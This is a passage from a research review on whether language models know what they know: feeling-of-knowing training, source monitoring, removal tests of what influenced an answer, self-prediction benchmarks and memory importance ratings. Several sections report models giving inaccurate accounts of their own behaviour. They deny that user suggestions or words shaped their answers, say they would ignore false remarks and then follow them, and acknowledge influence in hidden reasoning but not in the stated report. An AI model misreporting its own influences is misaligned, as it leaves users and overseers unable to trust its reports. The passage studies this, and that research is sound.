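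Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, looked more closely at whether such training teaches a model about its own knowledge. They put each trivia question and the question of whether the model knows the answer into separate conversations, so it couldn't judge by looking at an answer it had just written. Their measure is

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

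The hit rate is how often the model says it knows the answer when it does, and the false alarm rate is how often it says so when it doesn't. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. If the rates are equal, *d′* is zero.

Gemini 3 Flash's claims about what it knew matched its performance on 91% of questions, largely because it answered 93% of them correctly and claimed to know 96%. Park and colleagues' figures imply that it claimed to know 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, for a *d′* of 0.68. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made claims that matched their performance on fewer questions, but they had higher *d′* values, at 0.94 and 0.95.

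The training method makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. A copy earns a point for each right answer and another for each correct judgement of whether it knows the answer. The method then produces the next version of the model by shifting the weights towards those of the copies that scored best. If only judgement were rewarded, a model could get a perfect score by answering everything wrongly and always saying that it didn't know. All five open models improved, from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02.

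To test whether the models had merely learned which kinds of trivia they tend to know, Park and colleagues taught a small Qwen model facts about made-up events. Its accuracy on these facts rose from 1.45% to 51.64%, but *d′* went from 0.23 to 0.20. The 0.23 is based on a few accidental right answers, so the comparison is rough. The researchers then trained the model's judgement on ordinary trivia only, and *d′* on the made-up events rose to 0.65.

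Knowledge of topics doesn't easily explain that transfer, since the model had never been trained to judge whether it knew anything about these events. It may have relied on how familiar a question seemed. Fact training had used only half of the questions, so if the test included both halves, a model that recognised the ones it had trained on would do well. Such familiarity is a cue, but it would still count as privileged access in the sense used here, because it comes from the model's own training and an outside reader wouldn't have it.

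### What the judgement responds to

Koriat's students became more confident when more letters came to mind, even if the letters were wrong. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B after judgement training. They looked at 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. The average *J* was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.

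Text in the context could also mislead it. On another set of questions, the average *J* was 0.60 without added text. Unrelated words in front of the question lowered it to 0.18, although accuracy rose slightly. Related sentences containing false information raised it to 0.77, although accuracy fell slightly. A user's saved notes might likewise make a model surer of its general knowledge just because they mention the right subject.

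Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to find where in the model the judgement arises. They scrambled the model's representation of the words naming the question's subject, then restored the original internal state at one layer at a time and checked whether the original yes-or-no judgement returned. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier tracing studies of other models had found stored facts about a third of the way through. In the 7-billion-parameter model, recovery peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 with each of six versions of the judgement prompt.

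Fu and colleagues suggest that the model judges its knowledge in a separate step from recalling a fact. The tracing shows that internal states in late layers affect the judgement, which is part of what a causal route requires. But a model also determines its next word in late layers, so they might matter for any yes-or-no reply. A useful control would be to ask the model an unrelated yes-or-no question about the same subject, such as whether it is a person. If the effect peaked in the same layers, the tracing would provide little evidence about self-judgement in particular.

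By "feeling of knowing" they mean only a judgement of whether the model can answer, and they make no claim about experience. Their training rewards correct judgements and doesn't model how people infer knowledge from cues. Because they ran the cue experiments only on a trained model, they can't say whether the training created its sensitivity to cues. The locations they found may also depend on the prompts and interventions they used. They tested only fairly small models on short factual questions.

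### How many diary entries?

Knowing whether you can answer a question is different from knowing how much you know about a subject. If a user asks a model for everything it remembers about her daughter, a good reply includes all of it and nothing more.

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested this with invented diaries. They trained models on the diaries of up to 64,000 fictional people, with one to eight entries each. They also trained the models to recite all of a person's entries in order when asked, holding back the requests for 10% of the people for validation and testing. A reply counted as correct only if it contained every entry, word for word, and nothing else.

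Small models tended to recite a random number of diary entries. Larger ones usually stopped at the right place, and did as well on diaries with eight entries as on diaries with one. With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million parameters got 92% of the test requests exactly right. The scale needed for improvement varied a lot between types of model, and Flan-T5 improved only when both the model and the set of diaries were large.

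Prato and colleagues' experiment supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that sufficiently large models know how much they know about a person. The models may have recited diaries the way someone can sing a song to the end and stop without being able to say how many lines it has, because each line brings the next to mind until there are no more. When the researchers started a reply with the second entry, the models continued with the third and fourth, which fits this explanation well.

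A test of monitoring would ask the model for the number before it recites any entries. The question "How many diary entries by Tom do you know?" contains no clue to the answer, so an outside reader could only guess. If a model answered correctly without reciting anything, and without training on the numbers themselves, that would be good evidence that it had private information about the extent of its memory. Prato and colleagues used models from 2023 or earlier with at most 3 billion parameters, so newer ones may well do better at both tasks.

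### Who said it?

The evidence so far is about knowledge in the weights. Within a conversation, a model also has to keep track of where information came from, and mistakes can cause problems. For example, if the model and the user each suggest a recipe and the user then says "go with the recipe I suggested," a model that confuses who suggested which may use the wrong one.

Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined, which is one kind of source monitoring. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability for six models from the Gemma and Llama families. The model received either two words and had to copy the second, or one word and had to come up with a second to go with it. It then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had produced it itself,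 and how confident it was.

In the first experiment, this question came straight after each pair. Every model correctly identified all the words it had made up, but the models also tended to claim words as their own, and a model that claimed every word would get the same perfect score. On words from outside, accuracy ranged from 48%, about chance, to 100%.

Some errors on outside words began when the model failed to copy the word it was given. In one condition, the smallest Gemma model made this mistake on 63% of trials with outside words. If the model was given "sweet – candy" and wrote "sweet – sugar", it isn't clear which answer about the source is right, since "sugar" was its own word.

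In the second experiment, models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about where the words came from. The pattern reversed, and without feedback they correctly identified the source of 76% of the outside words but only 38% of their own. Ranjan and colleagues describe this as an advantage for outside words, which people also show. But most of the models had a *d′* of about zero, so they could hardly tell the two kinds apart. They had mostly switched from one default answer to another. One version of Gemma got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs.

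Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a *d′* of about 2 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. Its success suggests that the words were still in its context. Whether this was true of the other models should be checked, because Ranjan and colleagues left the context window at the software's default length. If that was too short for the whole conversation, the early pairs would have dropped out and the models could only have guessed.

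The task is also harder than deciding who first wrote a word, because the model had to copy the outside words and so both kinds appear in its own replies. To answer correctly, it must check whether the word was also in the user's message. People in a conversation rarely repeat everything they hear, so the copying may make models look worse at source monitoring than they would be in ordinary use.

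Telling models after each answer whether they were right had mixed effects. On average, it brought accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word. Llama 3.3 became slightly better at telling sources apart on the shorter lists, but it now tended to give higher confidence ratings to its wrong answers. The smallest Gemma model began to answer wrongly more often than not. Across the second experiment, stated confidence varied far more between models than between right and wrong answers.

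A better score wouldn't show privileged access, because anyone with the transcript can see who first wrote each word. Whether models can use their internal states to tell their own text from text someone else inserted is a separate question. The failures still matter for memory tools. Chen and colleagues found agents recording their own unanswered suggestions as facts about the user, and a model that has lost track of who said what will make that mistake more often.

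### Predicting what it will remember

None of these experiments tests a judgement of learning, in which a model predicts what it will recall later. The yes-or-no trivia questions and the hints in Cacioli's task both concern what a model can answer now, so a promise such as "I will remember that" needs a separate test.

For a chatbot with a memory system, the test could work as follows:

1. A user mentions 40 details during a long conversation. The experimenter chooses details that look about equally important.

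2. The experimenter makes two copies of the conversation. In one, the model reads a description of its memory system and rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is to recall each detail in a later conversation. In the other, nobody asks for ratings, and the memory system saves whatever it normally would.

3. A new conversation begins with only the saved memories available, and the experimenter asks about all 40 details.

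4. The experimenter calculates how well the ratings separate the details that the model recalled from those it didn't. A model from another company, which has read the same conversation and description, makes its own predictions for comparison.

The two copies matter because asking about a detail draws attention to it. If the system later summarised the same conversation that contained the ratings, a high rating could lead it to keep the detail, making the prediction come true. Psychologists can't avoid this problem in the same way because they can't copy a student.

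The experimenter could then run the change test by swapping the memory system. One version might save a detailed summary, and another might save nothing. A model told which version it is using should lower its ratings when nothing will be saved. If it isn't told, we shouldn't expect its ratings to differ, since it has no way to find out.

Asking for the ratings later probably wouldn't help a model, though it may help people. A detail in a model's context stays available until software removes it, so the model can read it a thousand words later without being able to predict whether the memory system will keep it.

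Results would also depend on who or what writes the memories. If the model writes its own notes, its prediction is partly a statement of what it plans to save, and it can make the prediction true by saving the note. If an unrelated program chooses what to save, the model is in the same position as any outside reader who knows how the program works. The most interesting case is a summary that the same model will write later, because the model then has to predict its own output, as in the Second Chance Game.

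## Experiments that remove information to check what models say influenced them

A user asks for a birthday cake recipe, and the model suggests a lemon cake without nuts. When she asks which of her saved notes affected the recipe, it names the one about her daughter's peanut allergy. The model may be right, or it might have suggested the same cake without the note, since most birthday cakes don't contain peanuts. To find out, someone can delete the note and ask for the recipe again.

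### The removal test

The full test takes four steps:

1. Give the model the request with all the notes in its context, and record its answer.

2. Ask the model which notes affected the answer.

3. Delete one note, keep everything else the same, and run the request again several times.

4. Restore the note, repeat step 3 for each of the others, and compare the changes with what the model reported.

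Step 3 needs several runs because models usually choose their words partly at random, so a recipe can change even when nobody has removed anything. The order of the first two steps matters too. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked models to answer a question and account for the answer in a single output. Asking for the account lowered the performance of the eight open models they tested by a median of 3.6 percentage points and changed some answers even when the information was complete.

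Attention weights are not a reliable substitute for removing information, although reading them would take much less computation because the model calculates them anyway. An attention weight measures only how much of a token's value goes into a mixture. If the value for "peanuts" in the earlier three-token example had been (0, 0), the token would have contributed nothing despite its weight of 0.705. A low weight can also mislead, because later tokens may already contain the information, and the model can then use those instead of the original note.

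Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, found that attention is a decent clue to which words influence a model but a poor guide to which ones it needs. In one model, words whose removal changed the next word received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention. But suppressing the 5% of prompt tokens that received the most attention lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on school mathematics from 91.6% to 76.1%. A number needed for the calculation and an irrelevant word that causes an error can both receive a lot of attention.

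### What single removals miss

Suppose the user has one note saying "daughter allergic to peanuts" and another saying "never suggest recipes with nuts". If we delete only one, the model still avoids peanuts because of the other, but if we delete both, it might suggest a recipe with peanut butter. If we only tested removing one note at a time, we would wrongly conclude that neither has any influence.

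This kind of redundancy is common when sources overlap. Javadov and colleagues gave ten models the same mathematical function as text and as an image. In 80.9% of cases, either version alone led to the same answer as both together, so removing one would not have changed the answer. When models named a film's genres from its poster and plot summary, however, neither source alone reproduced the answer they gave with both in 38% of cases. Removing one source at a time would then give each source full credit for the same answer.

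One remedy is to calculate each note's Shapley value, which is the average change in the outcome when that note is added, taken over every order in which the notes could be added. Each of the two nut notes would get half the credit, because each makes a difference only when it is added before the other. But ten notes have 1,024 possible combinations, and each needs several runs.

Removing a note also can't show how it would affect requests that weren't tested. The allergy note has no influence on the answer to a tax question, so a test made up of tax questions would rank it last. And removal can't detect the use of a note that only confirms what the model would have done anyway. If someone checks a recipe against her notes and finds it already safe, she has used the notes in an ordinary sense, but deleting them wouldn't have changed the recipe.

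### Do models admit that a suggestion changed their answer?

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ran the removal test on a large scale. Each question came with a piece of information that pointed to a right or wrong answer. In the main experiments this was a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its reply with a line listing any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had used only its own knowledge.

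The researchers then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. If *c* is the number of those four answers that match the suggestion, then

$$\text{influence}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the original answer matches the suggestion and } c\le 1\\ 0 & \text{if it does not match, or if } c\ge 3\\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A suggestion therefore counts as influential if the model follows it and would rarely give that answer without it. A false suggestion that the model corrects does not count, even though removing it would change the reply.

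The labels can also be wrong by chance, because they rely on a single answer with the suggestion and four without it. If a model gives the suggested answer 30% of the time with or without the suggestion, the rule would still label the suggestion influential in about 20% of runs, even though it has no effect. The problem is probably modest in practice, since annotators who examined 100 of one trained model's errors questioned only 8 of the labels.

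Zhou and colleagues scored the reports by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most suggestions have no influence. If 10 of 100 answers depended on a suggestion, a model that always writes "none" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50, the same as guessing. A second model that credits the suggestion in 6 of those 10 cases, and wrongly in 18 of the other 90, is right only 78% of the time, but it tells the user more, and its balanced accuracy is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.70.

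Eleven frontier models answered 1,708 questions on trivia and common misconceptions, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
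| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most models write "none" and GPT-5 mini credits the user, almost regardless of what influenced the answer. The newest models are no better than the older ones. Wrong suggestions influenced frontier models' answers in only 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia cases and 3.1% to 11.8% of misconception cases. A user who never sees an acknowledgement is therefore usually getting answers that didn't depend on her, but when one did, she is unlikely to find out.

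### Training the report

Zhou and colleagues also trained models to report more accurately what influenced them, with a method called CREDIT. They take a model's own replies and change only the last line, so that it names the supplied information if removing that information would have changed the answer, and reads "none" otherwise. They then train the model on the corrected replies. The labels come from the removal test, so nobody has to write them by hand.

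On a test set of 105 trivia questions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.80 to 0.90 in Qwen3-14B. In two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 0.60 to 0.87 and from 0.62 to 0.85. The frontier models were tested on the larger set with misconceptions, so these figures somewhat overstate the trained models' lead over them. On that larger set, three of the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81, still well above 0.66.

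The comparisons on Qwen3-8B help to explain the gain:

| What the researchers did | Balanced accuracy of the final statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49 |
| Told the model to name only information that changed its answer | 0.51 |
| Trained it to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | 0.50 |
| Trained it on final statements with shuffled labels | 0.50 |
| Trained it on correct final statements (CREDIT) | 0.86 |

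Since shuffled labels didn't help, the model must have learned more than how to write the last line. It is more surprising that training on the reasoning failed. That model learned to acknowledge, in the reasoning that users don't see, that a suggestion was shaping its answer, and it did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74. Its final statements stayed at chance, even when the researchers left the last line out of the training. A poor report therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information, because it may have produced that information a few sentences earlier.

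Some of CREDIT's success may not require self-knowledge, because an outside reader could say the suggestion influenced the answer whenever the two match. Zhou and colleagues tried this rule, and it scored between 0.76 and 0.89, close to the trained models. It works because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. It fails when the answer matches the suggestion but the model might have known it anyway, where it scores 0.50 by construction. The three models they tested on these cases scored 0.69 to 0.82 after CREDIT training.

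The model's reports contain information beyond whether its answer agrees with the suggestion, but a better outside reader might have that information too. Such a reader could infer that the suggestion probably mattered if the question is obscure and probably didn't if the answer is widely known. A fair comparison would be with a different model trained on the same labels to predict when Qwen3-8B needs help. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim that the reports are accurate, not that they show introspection. They think a claim of introspection would require showing that the influence can't be predicted from the supplied information.

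The task is also closely related to the feeling of knowing. To judge whether it needed a suggestion, a model has to judge whether it would have produced the answer by itself. The trained Qwen3-8B made more mistakes when its own knowledge was uncertain. In 32 of 50 cases where it failed to credit an influence, it presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge.

### Words that steer reasoning

Jiang and colleagues applied the removal test to single words. As a model reasoned through a question, they deleted one earlier word at a time from its reasoning and recalculated the probabilities of the next word. They called the deleted word a pivot word if deleting it changed the most likely next word, and the word the model had written was the most likely one either before or after the deletion. Then they asked the same model whether deleting that word would change what came next.

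In one example, Qwen-3.5-4B gave "complete" a 14.4% probability of being the next word in a sentence that began "While they are not a". Removing an "and" 17 words earlier lowered that probability to 8.5%, and "significant" overtook it at 12.1%. The model nevertheless classified the "and" as irrelevant.

Across three sets of questions, two Qwen models denied the influence of 31.3% to 79.7% of pivot words, and two Gemma models denied 10.7% to 46.4%. Larger models in the same family did not consistently do better.

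These denials are false as claims about the next word, but many of them may be harmless. "Complete" and "significant" were nearly tied, so a tiny nudge could swap them without affecting the argument. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured how much each word in the prompt affected the whole response:

$$\Delta_k=\left|L_{\setminus k}-L_{\text{full}}\right|$$

Here *L* is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to its original response, calculated with the full prompt and again with word *k* removed. They questioned the model about every word with a Δ of at least 0.1. That sounds small, but if the effect all runs in one direction, then over a response of 100 tokens it makes the response about 22,000 times more or less probable. The models denied the following shares of these words:

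| Model | School mathematics | Common misconceptions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 30.0% | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 38.5% | 18.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7% | 26.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.1% | 19.8% | 9.1% |

Jiang and colleagues say the Qwen models denied more than the Gemma models here too. That is true for mathematics, but Qwen-3.5-9B denied less than either Gemma model on misconceptions. Its 25% on exam questions is based on only eight words.

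The wording of the question probably inflated the denial rates in this table, because it described words such as "the" and "and" as almost always filler and gave examples. The question about the next word contained no such hint. Both sets of rates cover only words that had an influence, so they correspond to one half of balanced accuracy. A model that always answered that a word mattered would have a denial rate of zero, even if it couldn't tell which words had influenced it.

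### The same verdict from other readers

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.6, a Gemini model and human annotators (the researchers themselves) judge samples of the pivot words from the mathematics questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models' verdicts on their own words had a kappa of 0.55 to 0.66 with the outside models and 0.57 to 0.65 with the humans. The two outside models agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.68 to 0.72.

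Jiang and colleagues take this as support for the models' verdicts. But every word in these samples had changed a prediction, so the right answer was always yes, and when the model and an outsider agreed that a word didn't matter, both were wrong. The outsiders had only the text, and the model appears to have judged the words in much the same way, by whether a sensible writer would need them. Comparing how often each judge answered yes would be more direct. If the model answered yes for its pivot words more often than the outsiders did, without also doing so for words that had no effect, it would have some private information about the pivot words.

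In another check that supports this, three of the researchers rated 150 pivot words whose influence Qwen-3.5-4B had denied, and judged 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning. The model was therefore a fair judge of which words should matter, although it had been asked which words did matter.

A model's judgement of what should matter can still be useful. Jiang and colleagues tested an intervention called Online KV Suppression, which finds the most influential prompt word among those the model considered irrelevant. It sets that word's keys and values in the KV cache to zero and has the model answer again. Averaged over five sets of questions, accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points for Qwen-3.5-4B and by 1.1 to 1.5 points for the other three models. The largest gain was on school mathematics, where Qwen-3.5-4B went from 72.3% to 81.2%.

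Suppressing the most influential word regardless of the verdict reduced accuracy on the same questions to 44.2%, presumably because that word was often a number in the problem. So the verdicts did contain information that the influence measurements lacked, but other models could also provide it. When GPT-5.6 or Gemini chose the word instead, Qwen-3.5-4B scored 82.7% and 83.0% respectively, slightly better than with its own choice.

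(Zeroing a word in the cache isn't the same as deleting it. In the three-token example, a zero key for "peanuts" would give it a score of 0 on the allergy question, and it would still take 11% of the attention, all of it wasted on an empty value.)

### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of questions that a model can answer correctly only if it predicts what it would do. One question was whether adding a false remark to an arithmetic problem would change the model's answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered no and wrote that they would trust the arithmetic. In ten trials per model, the remark changed GPT-5.5's answer nine times and Gemini's all ten times.

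In the benchmark's component-attribution task, the researchers divide a prompt into three parts, remove each in turn, and ask the model which removal would change its answer most. One prompt asked how many hours two people would need to finish a jigsaw puzzle, and added that the model should give a smaller number than it calculated. Claude Opus 4.7 said that this odd instruction mattered most, but it had ignored the instruction in all five trials, and removing it changed nothing. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed the result every time, mostly to 60, the number of minutes. The model had picked the part that looks most important, which many readers would also pick.

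In another task, confidence recall, a prediction can easily pass for a memory. The model answers a question and states its confidence. In a separate run, the researchers ask it to recall the confidence it gave earlier. It has no access to the earlier run, so it can only predict what it would have said. If it writes that it remembers being 90% sure, the number may be accurate, but the memory is confabulated. A user who asks a model how it felt about something last month will get the same kind of answer if the model's context has no record of that conversation.

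Zeng and colleagues scored models on how far they beat a dummy predictor that uses only the overall pattern of the model's behaviour. If a model's answer changes in 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so only accuracy above 95% counts as skill. A score of zero means the model did no better than the dummy predictor. Of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147.

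The researchers compare the average skill of 0.147 with a maximum of 1, but on many tasks the real maximum is much lower. A model that matched its own behaviour perfectly in the 5% example would have a skill of only 0.05. In the confidence task, the score is one minus the squared error. If a model's stated confidence always falls between 0.8 and 1, a dummy that always guesses 0.9 scores at least 0.99, so the skill can be at most 0.01. The models clearly make basic mistakes about themselves, but the average doesn't mean they know only 15% of what they could.

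Zeng and colleagues trained three families of open models with rewards for correct predictions, which raised the average prediction skill of all three. To test whether the models had learned about themselves specifically, they also had trained models predict each other's behaviour, and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. In one pairing, the stronger Qwen model was better than a Llama model at predicting how often edits would change the Llama model's answers. Self-prediction did have an advantage in the pairing of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

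An outsider could do as well or better, which counts against the idea that the improvement came from privileged access but doesn't show that such access is absent. A good doctor may predict a patient's reaction to a drug better than the patient can, even though only the patient feels the symptoms. Detecting a small private advantage would require an outsider about as capable as the insider.

### Evidence for private information

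According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without writing the response. Each model predicted its own outputs better than other models could, as one would expect if models had privileged access to themselves. CREDIT hasn't been tested against outside predictors in this way.

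A model might predict its own response in a fairly simple way, by working out the response internally and then reporting the feature that the question asks about, such as whether the response would be in favour. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call self-simulation. It would give the model private information about what it is going to say, but not about why.

Self-simulation may also explain why Zeng and colleagues got a different result. A model can predict one response with one simulation, but to predict how often an edit would change the response, it must simulate both versions several times each and compare them, which is much harder in a single pass.

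Plunkett and colleagues went after the reasons for a model's choices. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including ceiling height and floor area. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted total:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

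Say a character gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and two condos differ only in those attributes. A condo with values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for floor area would beat one with 0.4 and 0.2 by 52 to 24. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. They then inferred the models' weights from new choices the models made, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute.

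| Correlation between reported weights and the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained to report weights for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can report something about its own decision-making that a reader of the prompt couldn't guess. Nobody could use common sense to work out whether Macbeth likes low ceilings, and the original models were close to useless when given the same question. The accuracy is moderate, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation. People don't do much better, though, as the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for human choices is about 0.80.

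Training on reports also improved the models' accuracy about preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. These figures are less impressive than they look, because common sense helps here. For example, another model could probably guess how much weight Jean Valjean would give to the price of breakfast cereal.

Even with the random preferences, it is unclear whether the model's decision process causes its report. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices may have taught the models to describe the preferences as a side effect, without introspection. The reports would then match the choices without being caused by the process behind them, and we can't distinguish this from introspection by experiments on behaviour alone.

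### From suggestions and preferences to saved notes

An experimenter can remove a saved note from the context, just as they can remove a user's suggestion. But Zhou and colleagues' results depend heavily on how the information reaches the model. When an answer key appeared in the system prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported its influence with a balanced accuracy of 0.96. When a user suggested the answer, the same model scored 0.53. With a more neutral note in the system prompt, it reported being influenced 100% of the time when the note had affected its answer and 96% of the time when it hadn't.

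This matters for memory because products deliver notes in different ways. A model that reads a note through a memory tool receives it as a tool output, and untrained Qwen3-8B credited 94% of influential tool outputs but also 49% of those that had no influence. Other applications appear to put memories at the start of the conversation, possibly in the system prompt. CREDIT helped least with system-prompt notes, raising Qwen3-8B's score only from 0.62 to 0.63. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for reports about tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. A developer who wants accurate reports about memories should therefore train and test on memories in the format that the product uses.

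Many notes also affect replies that have no single right answer, so their influence is harder to score than a suggestion's. The note "Prefers British spelling" can influence a reply to varying degrees without pointing to a particular one. An experimenter could count British spellings with and without that note, but a note that the user is recently bereaved would change a reply's tone, which is much harder to measure. A model might report such influences better or worse than it reports taking a trivia answer from a suggestion.

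A weakness of self-simulation here is that the model has to judge the allergy note's influence while the note is still in its context. It may be able to work out what recipe it would write with the note, but it also has to work out what it would write without the note, like a juror told to disregard something she has just heard.

The models' reports in Plunkett and colleagues' study most closely resemble statements about how important a memory is, since the models put a number on how much each factor counted. But those preferences were trained into the models' weights, whereas a note affects a model through its context, so a model that can report the influence of one may not be able to report the influence of the other. The study's use of randomly assigned preferences would be worth copying. Researchers could train some copies of a model to follow notes about food closely and mostly disregard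 notes about travel, and train other copies to do the opposite. All the copies would then get the same notes, so if each one correctly reported its own pattern, it couldn't have done so by reading the notes.

To test a model's judgment about a missing memory, the experimenter reverses the removal test, restoring the missing information and checking whether the model predicted the effect. Javadov and colleagues did this with missing text and images. When a model had only a film's poster or only its plot summary, restoring the other changed the model's list of genres in a median of 70.1% of cases, while the models predicted a change in a median of 9.6%.

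That gap exaggerates their overconfidence, because the researchers asked each model to name the answer it would give with the missing input. A model that expects its answer to change, but can't tell how, may still do best by naming its current answer. The researchers also asked the models whether the information they had was sufficient, which is a fairer question. The models had called it insufficient in a median of only 13.9% of the cases where restoring the input changed the answer. A model whose memory search returned the note about lemon icing but not the one about peanuts may likewise see no reason to search again.

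For notes in the context, operators can test influence directly by removing notes and rerunning the model, instead of relying on its report. With 40 notes and four reruns for each, every question requires 160 extra answers, which is practical for an audit but not for everyday use. With CREDIT, the model reports what influenced it in the same pass as its reply, with almost no extra computation, but the trained Qwen3-8B was wrong about one time in six. When the stakes are high, Zhou and colleagues recommend using such reports alongside reruns, not in place of them.

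## Whether importance ratings predict which memories prove useful

Deleting a note and rerunning a request shows whether the note changed that answer, but deciding which notes to keep requires knowing whether they will improve performance on later tasks. Many agent systems have a language model predict this by rating each note's importance as the system saves it. Performance on later tasks can then show whether the prediction was accurate.

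### How systems use a rating

Generative Agents, a 2023 system in which language models controlled simulated people, is the usual reference point. A model rated the importance of each memory from 1 to 10. The system chose which memories a character should draw on by combining this rating with how recent each memory was and how relevant it was to the current situation.

Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the "Digital Me"*, used the same three ingredients in a chatbot that talks on behalf of a particular person. GPT-4o reads some background about the person and rates each memory from 0 to 10. For every new message, the program then computes

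$$\text{score}=\bar R+\bar I+\bar S$$

Here *I* is the importance rating, *S* is how closely the memory's embedding matches the message, and *R* is recency. The bars mean that the program first puts all three on a common scale. Recency has its own formula:

$$R=0.4\times 0.9^{\,t_c}+0.6\times 0.6^{\,t_a}$$

The score depends on how long ago the system created the memory (*t_c*) and how long ago it last recalled it (*t_a*). A memory created ten time steps ago and last recalled two steps ago gets 0.4 × 0.349 + 0.6 × 0.36, or about 0.36. Coll and colleagues found these constants by trial and error.

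Suppose an assistant that uses this score gets the request for a birthday cake recipe. The allergy note is old but highly rated, and it scores 0.1 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.4 for relevance, a total of 1.4. A recent note about lemon icing scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, a total of 1.6, so it ranks higher despite its low importance rating. With room for 25 memories, as in Coll's chatbot, both notes would probably reach the model, so the rating matters most when there are many notes and little room for them.

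In other systems, later use can outweigh the first rating. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Memory Orchestration for Personalized Persistent Agents*, rank memories by

$$(I+P)\,\ln(1+C)\,e^{-\lambda t/\ln(1+C)}$$

where *I* is a model's rating from 1 to 10, *P* is the memory's similarity to a profile of the user, *C* is how often the system has recalled it, *t* is the time since the last recall, and λ sets how fast the score decays. A high rating is a big head start. If two memories both have a similarity of 0.5 and the system has just recalled both, a memory with a rating of 2 needs 13 recalls to overtake one with a rating of 9 and a single recall. The model never revises its rating, because Liu and colleagues judged that repeating it would take too much computation.

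### Criteria in the prompt

A rating would be more informative if the model had to work out for itself what makes a memory important, but the developers of recent systems often tell it. *SF-AMS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model five weighted criteria for a rating between 0 and 1. The table below applies those weights to a note about a user's divorce and one about her server's port number. The scores for each criterion are invented, but most readers would probably choose similar ones.

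| Criterion | Weight | Divorce | Server port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 30% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Relevance to core identity | 25% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Usage frequency | 20% | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Timeliness | 15% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Emotional intensity | 10% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The criteria determine the ranking without considering what the agent will use the notes for. Even if the user needed the port every day, a full score for usage frequency would raise its total only to 0.35. Usage frequency makes up a fifth of the rating, but the prompt includes only one message and the reply, so the model's score for it is a guess.

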